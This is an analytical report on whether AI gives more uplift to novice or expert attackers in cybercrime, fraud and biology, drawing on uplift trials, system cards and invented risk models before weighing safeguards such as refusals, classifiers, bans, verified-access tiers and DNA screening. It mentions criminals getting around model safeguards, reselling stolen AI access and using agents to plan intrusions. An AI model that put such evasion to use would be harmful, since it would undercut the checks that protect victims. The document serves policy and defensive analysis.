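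Two years later, the NCSC's main prediction about novices, that they would break into more devices and accounts, looked correct. The intruder Amazon described had done so. The prediction that novices would get no help in moving through a network looked too cautious. The intruder gave an AI service the layout of an already compromised network and asked for a plan to reach further systems. AWS doesn't report whether that plan worked, but the intruder did take over the central account systems of several organisations.

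The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, predicted that skilled criminals would find ways around AI models' safeguards and sell the resulting tools as a service, which would help novices "from a low base". The NCSC expected that only highly capable states would be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced attacks, and thought it unlikely that anyone would fully automate such an attack by 2027. In AISI's tests, models have since taken over a well-secured network without human help, although nobody was defending it.

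In its 2026 annual review, the NCSC put more weight on the volume of attacks. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Two of its forecasts concern established attackers. It expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in cyber operations by 2028, and it thinks it highly likely that someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by then.

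Novices could have a larger role under another forecast. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale. Someone with as little skill as Amazon's intruder could take part in such attacks.

### Criminals who supply other criminals

In a report dated 8 September, Google's threat intelligence team described how attackers were obtaining AI. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, writes that the team found both criminal and state-backed groups increasingly using AI to automate and expand their attacks. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, adds that attackers had moved from simple requests to agents and were stealing access to paid AI services and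 cloud computing.

An attacker with few resources may still be highly skilled. Stolen access greatly helps a good hacker who has no money, because it removes one of the advantages rich gangs have over poor ones. It also helps novices, but only with the hacking.

A group Google tracks as UNC6780 collected login details for AI tools and sold them to other criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. The group also released malware that anyone could copy, and Google expected others to imitate its methods. If beginners buy the stolen access, their entry into crime depends on an established group expanding its operations.

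Google had earlier said that the underground market for illicit AI tools matured in 2025 and made it easier for less sophisticated attackers to get started. This is hard to reconcile with what Hughes and colleagues found, which was that little had changed on criminal forums by December 2025. Google described what sellers offered, while Hughes and colleagues also read what customers thought of it. The disagreement mattered less by autumn 2026, because attackers could combine free software made for defenders with cheap models and no longer needed a criminal product.

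### Telling new offenders from busier ones

Investigators could separate the two explanations with information that counts of attacks leave out.

| What to measure | If newcomers are behind the rise | If existing offenders are doing more |
|---|---|---|
| People arrested | More first-time offenders | Mostly people already known to the police |
| Distinct groups | Many more | About the same number |
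| Attacks by each existing group | Little change | A steep rise |
| Victims | More small and poorly defended ones | Larger ones, or more of every size |
| Typical loss per attack | Lower | The same or higher |

Averages can be misleading. In an invented example, 20 groups each carry out 10 attacks a month. AI then lets each group carry out 30, and 400 newcomers carry out one each. The average per attacker, counting each group as one, falls from 10 to about 2.4, even though every original group now carries out three times as many attacks.

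| Invented example | Attacks per month before | Attacks per month after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 existing groups | 200 | 600 |
| 400 newcomers | 0 | 400 |
| All attackers | 200 | 1,000 |
| Average per attacker | 10 | 2.4 |

Existing groups have tripled their activity and account for half of the 800 extra attacks, even though the average falls by three quarters, which makes the increase look like the work of newcomers alone. If an existing group causes $500,000 of damage per attack and a newcomer $20,000, existing groups also account for 96 per cent of the extra damage. Investigators would see this only if they followed the same groups over time.

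Attackers are difficult to track when they all use the same software, because AI agents make their attacks more alike, as they did in Yu and colleagues' trial. Investigators who group attacks by method could mistake a dozen unrelated beginners for one gang, and so underestimate the number of newcomers. They could also mistake one gang for several if it uses AI to vary its methods.

Arrests identify actual people, but they come late. Someone who broke into a Japanese company in October 2026 may not appear in court until well into 2027. The police are also likely to catch careless beginners first, so even if many of those arrested were first-time offenders, that would be weak evidence that AI does more for the unskilled, unless their share had grown.

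A shift towards smaller victims could come from either newcomers or existing gangs. Newcomers will probably start with easy targets, which are often small. But cheaper attacks also make small companies more worthwhile for existing gangs with time to spare.

Losses are the most useful measure of total harm, as long as investigators look at the typical loss as well as the total. Jaguar Land Rover reported direct costs of about £196 million from a single attack in 2025, according to Constantin. That is about 1.3 per cent of the yearly cost of malicious cyber activity to British organisations, which government research puts at £14.7 billion. One attack of that size could hide a large fall in the typical loss. Japan's regulator could make a similar check by comparing the median number of people exposed per incident before and after September.

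The speed of the rise in Japan is weak evidence that existing offenders were behind it. An established group can add an agent to an operation that already has servers, partners and buyers, while a newcomer has to decide to offend, get the software working and find a way to profit. But free software and cheap models could have reached thousands of curious people within weeks, and those who only wanted to break in did not need buyers. Most likely, newcomers carried out a fair share of the extra break-ins and established groups caused most of the extra losses, but without a count of the offenders this is only a guess.

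## Laboratory and computer trials in biology

There has been no wave of biological attacks to study, so the evidence comes mainly from trials. The results of two trials published in February 2026 seem to conflict. AI made no clear difference to how many novices finished the work in a real laboratory, but it made novices several times as likely to be right on written and computer tasks.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

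*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people recruited around Boston who had no more than two weeks' experience of the main laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. From June to August 2025 they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

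Participants received training only in safety and, before random assignment, in how to use AI. They received a goal for each of five tasks and had to work out the method themselves. Three core tasks represented stages in producing a virus and used a harmless virus as a stand-in.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within what chance would produce. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 40 per cent would finish with AI and 19 per cent without. They calculate that, because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

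Other measures suggest that AI did help. In cell culture (keeping living cells healthy and growing), 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. As in RAND's hacking trial, AI seems to have helped novices get started more than it helped them finish.

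After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, though the probability that it helped was 86 per cent under the model.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study by Hong and colleagues, sets a stricter standard, counting "real uplift" only when AI makes a beginner competent at a complex technical task. Few participants reached that level of competence, with or without AI.

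In the trial, people with less experience of biology, or lower scores on a reasoning test, did not gain detectably more from AI than the others. But the researchers could check this only for cell culture, and all the participants were beginners.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who could program, worked on longer computer tasks with time limits of up to 13 hours. They usually did one task each, with or without AI.

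AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues' headline figure of 4.16 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

Experts had taken four of the eight tests, and novices with AI beat them on three. In virology, for example, the novices scored 28 per cent and the experts 22 per cent. In molecular biology, the experts scored higher, with 33 per cent to the novices' 25. The comparison favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The experts also worked without AI, so the trial cannot show which group gains more from it.

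The novices often did worse than the AI did alone. On the molecular biology test, the AI alone scored 49 per cent, nearly twice the score of the novices who used it. The novices beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, but a few participants had found some of that test's questions online.

AI gave novices no advantage on one long virology task, where they scored 58 per cent without it and 53 per cent with it. The researchers had given everyone the most relevant scientific paper, and suggest that finding it would have been the hard part. If they are right, AI adds less for a novice who already has a good guide, much as it adds less for a beginner in cybercrime who can rent a finished tool. However, the result is weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

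### Why the laboratory results were weaker

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, which people gain mainly by watching and practising. Examples include keeping a culture free of contamination and recognising unhealthy cells. In the study by Hong and colleagues, participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those in the AI group rated it above any single model.

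Yet AI had its clearest benefit in cell culture, which depends heavily on this kind of skill. More than half of the people without AI also succeeded at it, which surprised the researchers. The AI group did no better at finishing molecular cloning, which involves assembling pieces of DNA. Part of that task was choosing the right components, which could be done on paper, but the models' choices were often wrong. People with AI first requested supplies sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones.

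*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations with AI by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, supports this reading. It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so missing tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Its summary contrasts a mid-2025 model that recommends the wrong components and method with a 2026 model that recommends the right ones. Better models can remove this obstacle even if novices' manual skills don't improve, so the 2025 result probably understates what a novice could do now.

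Many participants also used AI badly. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never showed it a picture, although a photograph might have revealed what had gone wrong. Heavier users, however, were not detectably better at cell culture. In the computer trial, novices who deferred more to AI tended to score higher. Novices may therefore have overridden good answers in the computer trial and followed bad ones in the laboratory. Experts are more likely to know when to trust AI.

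Answering a question is also easier than doing the work because somebody has already defined the problem. In a laboratory, a novice must notice and describe a problem before AI can help. For this reason, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a test of 100 routine tasks. Older tests use charts and images from scientific papers, which may lack the ambiguity of failed experiments and conflicting observations. The new test still measures how well AI interprets results but doesn't require anyone to produce them.

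*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two trials, concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. One would expect this from the workplace studies. The laboratory trial also left out some of the practical difficulty, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate stages into one project.

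Models have improved a great deal on written tests since these trials. SecureBio found in April 2026 that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on its tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, which it released in June, scored 56 per cent on the virology test. A novice who copied the model's answers would have scored about twice as high as the novices who used AI in Zhang and colleagues' trial.

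However, such scores are weak evidence about laboratory work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that models now get close to full marks on most public multiple-choice tests in this area, so those tests can't measure further progress. At least one of them was not designed to measure practical laboratory knowledge.

### What trained biologists gain

OpenAI compared experts and novices directly in January 2024, when it tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists and 50 students. The biologists' answers improved slightly more than the students', but neither gain was large enough to rule out chance. GPT-4 is now obsolete, and Hong and colleagues class the trial among those that tested written planning and information-gathering, not laboratory work.

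The evidence from 2026 comes mostly from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), for a life sciences model, includes benchmarks, which measure what the model can do but not how much it adds to an expert's abilities. Anthropic has also run exercises with people.

For its card on Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or defence to write a plan for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten who used an earlier model. They also did significantly better than six who had only the internet. But none of them wrote a complete plan, and the AI working alone did about as well, with an average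 of 4.0.

Reducing the failures in a plan from 6.6 to 4.3 does not help someone who cannot find the rest, because the procedure still fails. A specialist who recognised the last four mistakes could fix them and have a working plan much faster than by writing one from scratch. Improvements that leave a few serious errors therefore favour experts, even if the AI's draft is equally good for everyone.

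Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts in fields such as virology and biosecurity to rate Mythos Preview's help. The median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Several concluded independently that the model "helps most where the user knows least", which would mean that it narrows skill gaps among experts. One warned that this could be an illusion, because people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field.

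An exercise with Mythos 5 suggested that AI can replace some specialist knowledge. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with someone skilled in using AI and gave the pairs 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from an imaginary disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the pairs with a generalist beat all three pairs with a specialist. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

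Chance could explain that result, because if all six teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. Even equal performance would be notable if the specialists would have been well ahead without AI, but nobody tested that, since every team had the model. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. The specialists' remaining advantage was that they noticed technical details the model had missed.

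Skill mattered more in the tests that dealt with weapons. Experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 judged their own plans largely feasible, while Anthropic's science fellows, who worked from similar instructions, produced plans that were only marginally feasible. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes, and the others carried those mistakes forward. In the chemistry tests of Mythos 5, the model also helped people more if they already knew more, though non-experts who used it still did much better than a group with only the internet.

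These comparisons show how well people did with AI, but experts would have been ahead without it too, so they don't show whom AI helped more. The samples are also very small. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that Anthropic may have relied on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry, and did not ask outsiders to check its conclusion. Two of the three chemists rated the model as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a zero.

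The newest results are consistent with the earlier ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's findings from November that a specialist team wrote the highest-rated report, but that no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. Their equivalent estimate for work done with an earlier model was 8.4 days. Mowshowitz doubts that tests like these would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

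Experts in neighbouring fields may have more to gain from AI than either amateurs or leading specialists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that they could use it to fill gaps in their knowledge. A trained biologist already has the practical skills that Hong and colleagues' novices lacked and can recognise many bad answers, but still has a lot to learn about an unfamiliar speciality.

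### When one person could be enough

Even if each expert gains more from AI than each novice, AI's most important effect in biology may be to make more people capable of causing harm, because a single successful attack could do more damage than all other misuse combined. The risk then depends on the chance that someone is both willing and able to carry out such an attack.

In an invented example, one in a million people capable of serious misuse is willing to attempt it. If 30,000 people are capable, the expected number of willing people among them is 0.03, and the chance of at least one is about 3 per cent. If AI raises the number of capable people to 3 million, the expected number rises to 3 and the chance to about 95 per cent. Zhang and colleagues warn of this kind of growth when they write that more people could now get enough rare knowledge to attempt serious misuse.

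One objection is that the novices were capable on paper, which is different from being capable in a laboratory. If only 1 per cent of them could do the practical work, the number of capable people would rise from 30,000 to about 60,000, and the expected number both willing and capable would be 0.06 instead of 3.

Another reply is that AI may do more harm by helping a skilled attacker past one obstacle. Suppose a project has five stages, and a skilled attacker has a 90 per cent chance of getting through each of the first four but only a 10 per cent chance at the fifth, because they lack a specialist. Their overall chance of success is 6.6 per cent. If AI raises their chance at the fifth stage to 50 per cent, the overall chance rises to 33 per cent. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not replace most world-class experts but could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially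 improve that team's chances.

A novice with a 10 per cent chance at every stage would succeed one time in 100,000. Suppose AI raises both desk stages to 90 per cent. The novice's chance of success then depends on how much AI helps in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate can serve as an illustration of that help. The table uses the 0.03 willing experts from the earlier example and the 2.97 willing newcomers.

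| Invented example | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success with AI | Expected successes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 6.6% | 33% | 0.0079 |
| Novices, no help in the laboratory | 0.001% | 0.08% | 0.0024 |
| Novices, each laboratory stage 1.42 times as likely to succeed | 0.001% | 0.23% | 0.0069 |
| Novices, each laboratory stage 2.62 times as likely to succeed | 0.001% | 1.5% | 0.043 |

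If AI helps novices only with desk work, skilled attackers add about three times as much risk as novices. At the central estimate, the two groups add nearly equal risk, and at the top of the range, novices add more than five times as much as skilled attackers. The best laboratory trial so far is therefore too imprecise to show which group adds more risk, even if every other number in the example were right.

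Those other numbers matter just as much. If a novice's chance at each laboratory stage were 1 per cent instead of 10, all three novice figures would fall a thousandfold and skilled attackers would dominate. Skilled attackers might also do more damage when they succeed. Anthropic separates help for people with basic technical training, who might produce known weapons, from help for expert teams developing new ones. It associates new weapons with damage far beyond that of COVID-19 in its card for Mythos Preview. As a precaution, it treats its recent models as though they provide the help with known weapons, but it judges that they fall short of the threshold for new ones.

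Trained biologists outside the relevant speciality could add more risk than either group in the example. Suppose there are 300,000 of them, each as unlikely to be willing as members of the other two groups, with a 10 per cent chance of passing each desk stage and a 50 per cent chance of passing each laboratory stage. If AI raises the chance at each desk stage to 90 per cent but does not help in the laboratory, their overall chance of success rises from about 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent. With 0.3 of them expected to be willing, that adds 0.03 expected successes, nearly four times as many as the skilled attackers add.

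## Which safeguards work against whom

In the first invented example, novices with AI cause $12 million of harm a year and experts with AI cause $130 million. Removing half of the novices would prevent $6 million of that harm. Cutting the experts' output by 10 per cent would prevent $13 million, which is more than removing every novice would.

A chance of catastrophe can reverse that order. The last column below adds the $20 million in expected harm from rare disasters caused by novices, taken from the earlier example.

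| Measure in the invented example | Saving from ordinary crime | Saving if novices can cause disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Remove half of the novices | $6 million | $16 million |
| Cut experts' output by 10 per cent | $13 million | $13 million |
| Cut everyone's success by 10 per cent | $14.2 million | $16.2 million |

Removing half of the novices is worth more than the cut in expert output if each novice's expected damage from disasters exceeds $7,000 a year. That threshold is equivalent to each novice having a one-in-a-million annual chance of causing a $7 billion disaster.

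However, this assumes the measure removes novices at random. Most obstacles stop the least persistent people first, and someone who wants to cause mass death is likely to be persistent. If the half who give up account for only a tenth of the disaster risk, removing them saves $8 million, and the cut in expert output again saves more.

### Refusals, classifiers and bans

When an AI model refuses to help with an offence, people who can get the work done another way have to spend more time, effort or money on it. People who have no other way, most of whom are novices, become less likely to succeed.

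Developers also use classifiers, which automatically check what a model reads and writes. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's classifiers block prohibited requests, including those for ransomware or mass data theft, as they reach its most capable models. Refusals slowed many people in RAND's hacking trial and on the forums, but neither study shows how many crimes the refusals prevented.

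Classifiers may become more useful against experts as experts rely more on agents. An agent that runs a whole operation on a developer's servers leaves a record of all of it there, while an expert who only asks a few coding questions does not. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic is working on ways to detect attacks that an agent carries out in many steps. If that work succeeds, experts will be easiest to detect when they use a commercial model in the way that makes them most productive.

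Banning an account lowers n, the number of attempts, at least for a while. It does the most damage to an operation that depends on the model daily, like the Chinese espionage campaign. Guru and colleagues don't report what the users of the 832 banned accounts did next, so how long the bans interrupted their work is unknown.

Identity checks raise p, the chance of punishment, by connecting requests to a real person. This should worry skilled criminals as much as novices, but probably not hackers who work for their own government. Resold access weakens these checks. One response is to make stolen access expire sooner. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires organisations that want fewer restrictions to replace their access keys at least every seven days. The French-speaking activist's month-long campaign would have been harder if the stolen keys had expired every week.

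### More access for verified defenders

Security teams need many of the same abilities as attackers, so Anthropic and OpenAI offer trusted access to people who prove who they are. Anthropic has three tiers of access.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Most users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
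| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests and the tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but now taking longer |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. To join the Red Team tier, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a year-old business registration, at least two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier together with the US government.

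These requirements raise c for novices and most professional criminals, but only if they want that particular model. Someone who proves their identity may still intend harm, so Anthropic also keeps records of most members' use and can withdraw access.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the company was putting less emphasis on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who uses the most sensitive abilities. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. CyberScoop reported that they would have to pass identity checks like those banks use.

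OpenAI illustrates the difference with a request to demonstrate an attack on a known flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. By default, GPT-5.5 refused and offered defensive help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. For a verified user, it built the demonstration. We can't tell from this one example how many attackers the scheme stops.

Staged release gives selected defenders a new model before the public gets it. It lowers q for novices and experts alike, because attackers have to wait and defenders may meanwhile fix the flaws the model can find. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave organisations that secure critical software early access to its Claude Mythos models. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that these organisations found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July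 2026. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October.

A flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that finding flaws had become easier than ever, but that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### What a six-month delay is worth

The main objection to all these controls is that they apply only to models whose developers can enforce them. The Risky Business newsletter makes this objection in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. It interprets a warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that it is no longer possible to restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

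Most of the controls don't work on open-weight models. As AISI points out, a developer can't monitor a model, ban its users or withdraw it once anyone can run a copy. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in a test by SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Price is no barrier either, since AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with comparable closed models.

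The controls can still delay misuse. Lee and Barry compared models on a hacking index compiled by the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart place that score between those of GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162) in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), while the best closed models had reached 171. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

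The delay may now be shorter. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that a model whose weights became public in November matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks, a delay of about five months. AISI thinks the gap has broadly held since July, when it estimated four to seven months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the delay for general ability at only about three months.

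The Decoder reports an estimate that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, open-weight models' lag of six to seven months means the best closed models can handle tasks a little over twice as long as the best open-weight ones can.

Delaying attackers by a constant amount reduces harm only while AI keeps improving. If harm from AI-assisted attacks would otherwise double every year, attackers who are always six and a half months behind cause about 31 per cent less harm at any time. Once progress stops, they catch up and the reduction disappears.

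Defenders can make the benefit last by fixing flaws before attackers catch up. For example, if a new closed model finds 10,000 serious flaws and an open-weight model that can find the same ones appears six and a half months later, defenders have that long to fix them.

| Share of the remaining flaws that defenders fix each month | Flaws left after 6.5 months |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | About 5,000 |
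| 19 per cent | About 2,500 |
| 30 per cent | About 1,000 |

Fixing 19 per cent a month instead of 10 has the same effect as doubling the delay to 13 months. A delay therefore achieves little if the owners of vulnerable systems are slow to fix them. It would not have helped victims of the autumn's attacks who had left well-known weaknesses unfixed.

Some signs suggest that defenders are using the time. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) discusses the wave of serious flaws that became public in October 2026. He guesses that more people and resources have gone into fixing software, and interprets reports of overstretched response teams as a sign that the system is working. But he expects the steep rise in known flaws to take a long time to level off.

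### Fixes that reach users quickly

Installing security fixes lowers q no matter which model an attacker uses. It works especially well against novices such as Amazon's intruder. Experts can look for flaws that nobody has fixed, but that takes them more time.

Publishing a fix does not by itself make users safe. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that developers of the Firefox browser had published but users had not yet received. Working offline and without human help, the model turned them into successful attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. It failed with Google's Chrome, although Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, think a stronger model might succeed.

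That $1,000 is the whole budget of an amateur at the lowest level of RAND's scale, but a trivial sum for a gang. Delivering fixes sooner after they are published therefore works against both amateurs and gangs. It would also limit the damage if someone shared a finished attack with people who could not have made it.

Installing fixes quickly can be risky. A faulty update can stop a hospital or factory from working, so organisations like these often test fixes first. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that companies rely on, and they now have far more flaws to deal with because of AI. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic offers $35 million in credits for its models to organisations that help such volunteers secure their software.

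### Warnings to beginners

Booters, which knock websites offline for a fee, attract many people with little technical skill. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues used this market to study how offenders respond to the police. They used decoy machines to count attacks over five years, estimated from the trend and the season how many to expect, and looked for unusual drops.

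From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people in Britain searched for booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. The adverts warned young users that these attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had been rising in 2017 but stopped rising during the campaign, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. The number of attacks on British targets stayed flat until August, then jumped and began to grow again.

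Collier and colleagues infer that the adverts discouraged new users, and that newcomers had been causing the growth in Britain. This is some of the best available evidence that a safeguard can reduce the entry effect. But it comes from one campaign in one country, and the agency did not choose at random who saw the adverts. The researchers also counted British victims rather than British offenders, assuming that most attackers choose targets in their own country.

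In Becker's terms, a warning raises people's estimate of p, the probability of conviction. Collier and colleagues doubt that this explains the result. They argue that booter users tell one another that the attacks are harmless and practically legal, and that the adverts undermined this belief. Warnings should therefore work best for offences that beginners don't regard as serious crimes, and less well for offences such as extorting a hospital, which offenders already know is illegal.

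An AI company could add a similar warning when its model refuses a request. The notice in OpenAI's example tells users that they may have been flagged for a cybersecurity risk and directs security workers to trusted access, but doesn't mention the law. A legal warning would cost almost nothing to test and would reach people when they ask for help, as the search adverts did.

Small practical obstacles can also put beginners off. Collier and colleagues cite a study of one booter whose customers could no longer pay through PayPal. Only 11 per cent of those who had used PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Some of the rest may have gone to another booter, but the figure suggests that many customers of crime services will not go to much trouble.

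### Action against suppliers and scam compounds

Police can also act against the people who supply beginners, which reduces n and q for many customers at once and takes income from the more skilled people who run the services. Collier and colleagues found that the effect lasted much longer in some cases than in others.

| Event | Attacks compared with the expected number | Duration |
|---|---|---|
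| A large forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30 per cent fewer | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24 per cent fewer | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, then the biggest booter, April 2018 | 21 per cent fewer | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack network, and other police action, October 2018 | 40 per cent fewer | 8 weeks |
| The FBI announces three arrests and the seizure of 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32 per cent fewer | 10 weeks |

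Collier and colleagues conclude that sentencing had no consistent effect, despite the fall in October 2018. The fall varied widely between countries, and other disruptions happened around the same time. Closing many services or the place where they advertised worked better than closing a single service, probably because customers could not find a replacement as easily.

Such effects can wear off. After police took down many booters in December 2022, attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent but recovered in about six weeks, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*. Another round in May 2023 had almost no measurable effect, and the two biggest booters survived both rounds.

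Taking down rented services may become less effective against beginners if they can use free AI agents instead, but action against money launderers should still restrict these beginners.

Scam compounds need a different approach because many of their unskilled workers are trafficking victims. Rescuing them is worthwhile in itself but may not reduce fraud for long if syndicates replace them with AI. Removing the few specialists who extract and launder the money would probably disrupt the business much more than removing the same number of people who send messages.

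A modest increase in arrests would hardly affect the calculations of the people who run a criminal syndicate. If fewer than 0.05 per cent of perpetrators are caught, even a punishment equivalent to a $1 million fine has an expected cost of less than $500. Doubling the arrest rate would add less than another $500. Seizing money or equipment hurts the syndicate even if police haven't caught its leaders, who may live in a country that will not arrest them.

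### Delaying payments and making banks liable

When a bank holds a suspicious payment, the victim has time to reconsider and investigators have time to stop it. The hold lowers k, the share of the victim's loss that the offender keeps, and it also lowers the loss if the victim gets the money back. Holds work against both novices and experts, as long as the money goes through a bank.

The difference between stopping money and discouraging fraudsters can be large. The table uses the earlier example of an overcrowded fraud market to compare doubling each fraudster's yearly costs, from $10,000 to $20,000, with returning half the stolen money to victims.

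| Measure | Fraudsters | Amount stolen | Amount returned | Victims' final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 750 | $7.5 million | $0 | $7.5 million |
| Double each fraudster's costs | 500 | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Return half of the stolen money | 500 | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |

Raising fraudsters' costs and returning stolen money to victims each drive out 250 fraudsters. But in this crowded market the remaining fraudsters steal more, so only returning the money leaves victims better off. Raising costs would also help victims in a market with fewer fraudsters.

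But recovering only part of the money will not deter much automated fraud. In the earlier example, a scammer with a chatbot breaks even if one reply in 10,000 succeeds. If banks stop half of the money, the scammer needs two in 10,000. Banks would have to stop 99 per cent of the money to restore the break-even point of one in 100 that applied when a person did the writing. Stopping payments still saves victims money, even if it doesn't reduce the number of scam messages.

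Britain has tried both delays and liability. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. They must also reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. Reimbursement by itself only moves the loss from the victim to the banks, but it reduces total harm if it makes banks better at stopping fraud, including by closing the accounts that receive stolen money.

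Bank controls can delay honest payments, such as a deposit on a house, and may lead banks to close the accounts of innocent customers who look suspicious. They also do little about cryptocurrency payments, which are common in ransomware and romance baiting. They cannot recover the costs of downtime and repairs, which make up most of a ransomware victim's loss.

### Checks on DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. These checks make it harder to turn a plan into laboratory work, and they apply equally whether the plan came from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

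In the earlier invented biology examples, AI added about 0.045 expected successful attacks at the central estimate for novices, with skilled attackers accounting for 0.0079 of that total. If checks stopped 90 per cent of attempts in every group, the total would fall to 0.0045. If they stopped only half of the skilled attackers' attempts but still 90 per cent of everyone else's, it would fall to about 0.0076, and skilled attackers would account for about half of what remained.

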